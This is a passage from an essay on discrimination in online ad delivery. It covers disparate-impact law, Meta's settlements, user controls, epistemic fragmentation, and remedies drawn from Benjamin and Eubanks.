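American law has moved in the other direction. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own rules against disparate impact by organisations that receive federal money.

Disparate impact matters more for ad delivery than for most kinds of discrimination, because an auction can skew who sees an ad without anyone intending it. Agencies that pursue only deliberate discrimination will miss most of what the audits found.

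An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. Private groups and states can still sue, as the Equal Rights Center has done under local law in Washington. But a federal agency can investigate before it sues, while a private group has to build its case from test advertisements and survive a motion to dismiss before it can demand the company's records. Housing advertisers on Meta no longer have a federal regulator watching them, and this change came at about the time the 2022 settlement was due to lapse.

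### Can users protect themselves?

Giving users more control would avoid some of these problems, because a platform does not need to know someone's race to let her switch profiling off. Article 38 of the DSA already gives users of the largest platforms that choice for recommendations. In the United States, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General, 2026) announced a proposed settlement, then awaiting court approval, over harm to young users of Instagram and Facebook. *Statement on Meta’s Landmark Settlement with the US Government* (Stonelake, 2026) lists the option of a chronological feed among the settlement's terms.

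Sorting a feed by date avoids ranking posts by a guess about the reader, but it does not change who sees a job advertisement. The Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group, complains that the agreement leaves Meta's advertising business untouched, even though AI systems there now infer what will influence a young person and write messages based on it.

A deeper difficulty, Milano and Prunkl argue, is that users can object to unfair treatment only if they recognise it. Someone who sees only low-paid jobs in her feed cannot know whether everyone sees the same ones. Milano and Prunkl call this isolation "epistemic fragmentation", and compare it with the time before people had the term "sexual harassment". Carmita Wood could not explain what had happened to her at work until she spoke to Lin Farley at Cornell University, whose students had been comparing similar experiences. Those conversations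 produced the term, but people who each see a different feed have less to compare.

A shared vocabulary is not enough either. A woman may know what sex discrimination is and still not suspect it in her own case, because she doesn't know about a job advertisement she was never shown. Even a true explanation can mislead her. If a company tells an applicant that she lacked some qualification, she may accept this, although comparing all the applicants would show that the requirement mostly excludes women. The DSA's notices have the same limit because each one explains only an advertisement that the user saw.

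The hospital software supports this argument, since researchers, not patients, discovered its bias. But users are not completely isolated. Women on LinkedIn compared their reach with men's and started a public dispute, though their experiments were too rough to settle it. Users can also pool what they see. Benzaamia and colleagues got their notices from volunteers who had installed Who Targets Me, a browser extension that records the advertisements people receive. If enough volunteers also gave their age, sex and ethnicity, such a tool could make the comparison that no single user can, without the platform's cooperation.

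Imana and colleagues suggest letting users turn off relevance predictions for the advertisements that matter most, those for housing, jobs and credit, and keep them for everything else. Ruth would then no longer miss the job advertisement because of a low click forecast, but a higher bidder could still take its place, so the platform would also have to change how it prices these advertisements.

### What Benjamin and Eubanks propose

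VRS is meant to make Meta's choice of who sees a housing advertisement more even, on the assumption that Meta should keep making that choice. Benjamin and Eubanks also ask who decides what to build. In *Race After Technology*, Benjamin supports independent audits, but she is more interested in what she calls abolitionist tools, which people design to weaken an unjust institution instead of making it run more smoothly. One of her examples is Appolition, an app that rounds up users' purchases and puts the spare change towards bail for people in jail. She contrasts it with a company whose app also keeps people out of jail but extends surveillance by tracking them after their release.

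Her distinction is harder to apply to advertising, where often nobody wants to abolish an institution. Employers need to announce vacancies, and job-seekers want to hear about them. The nearest equivalent is probably a public listing that anyone can search, similar to the public search engines Noble wants. The 2019 settlement created something like this by requiring Facebook to put all current housing advertisements in a searchable library. A user who is not shown an advertisement through the auction can still find it there if she knows the library exists.

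Eubanks ends *Automating Inequality* with two tests for any system aimed at poor people: whether it increases their self-determination, and whether anyone would tolerate it if it were aimed at people who are not poor. The second test works well for a welfare office, but most platform profiling would pass it because richer people accept the same profiling every day. The first test is harder to pass. VRS fails it because users cannot see or choose the adjustment, but a switch that turns off relevance predictions would pass.

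Eubanks also proposes an oath for engineers, modelled on the one doctors take, and argues for cash support without punitive conditions. An oath would be hard to enforce against a company that rewards its engineers for clicks. More generous support would not balance an advertisement's audience, but it would reduce the harm to someone who needs work and misses a job advertisement. It would also address a problem that neither VRS nor the DSA can solve, which is that most users may be unable to afford the rent on an advertised home even if the advertisement reaches Black and white users proportionately.
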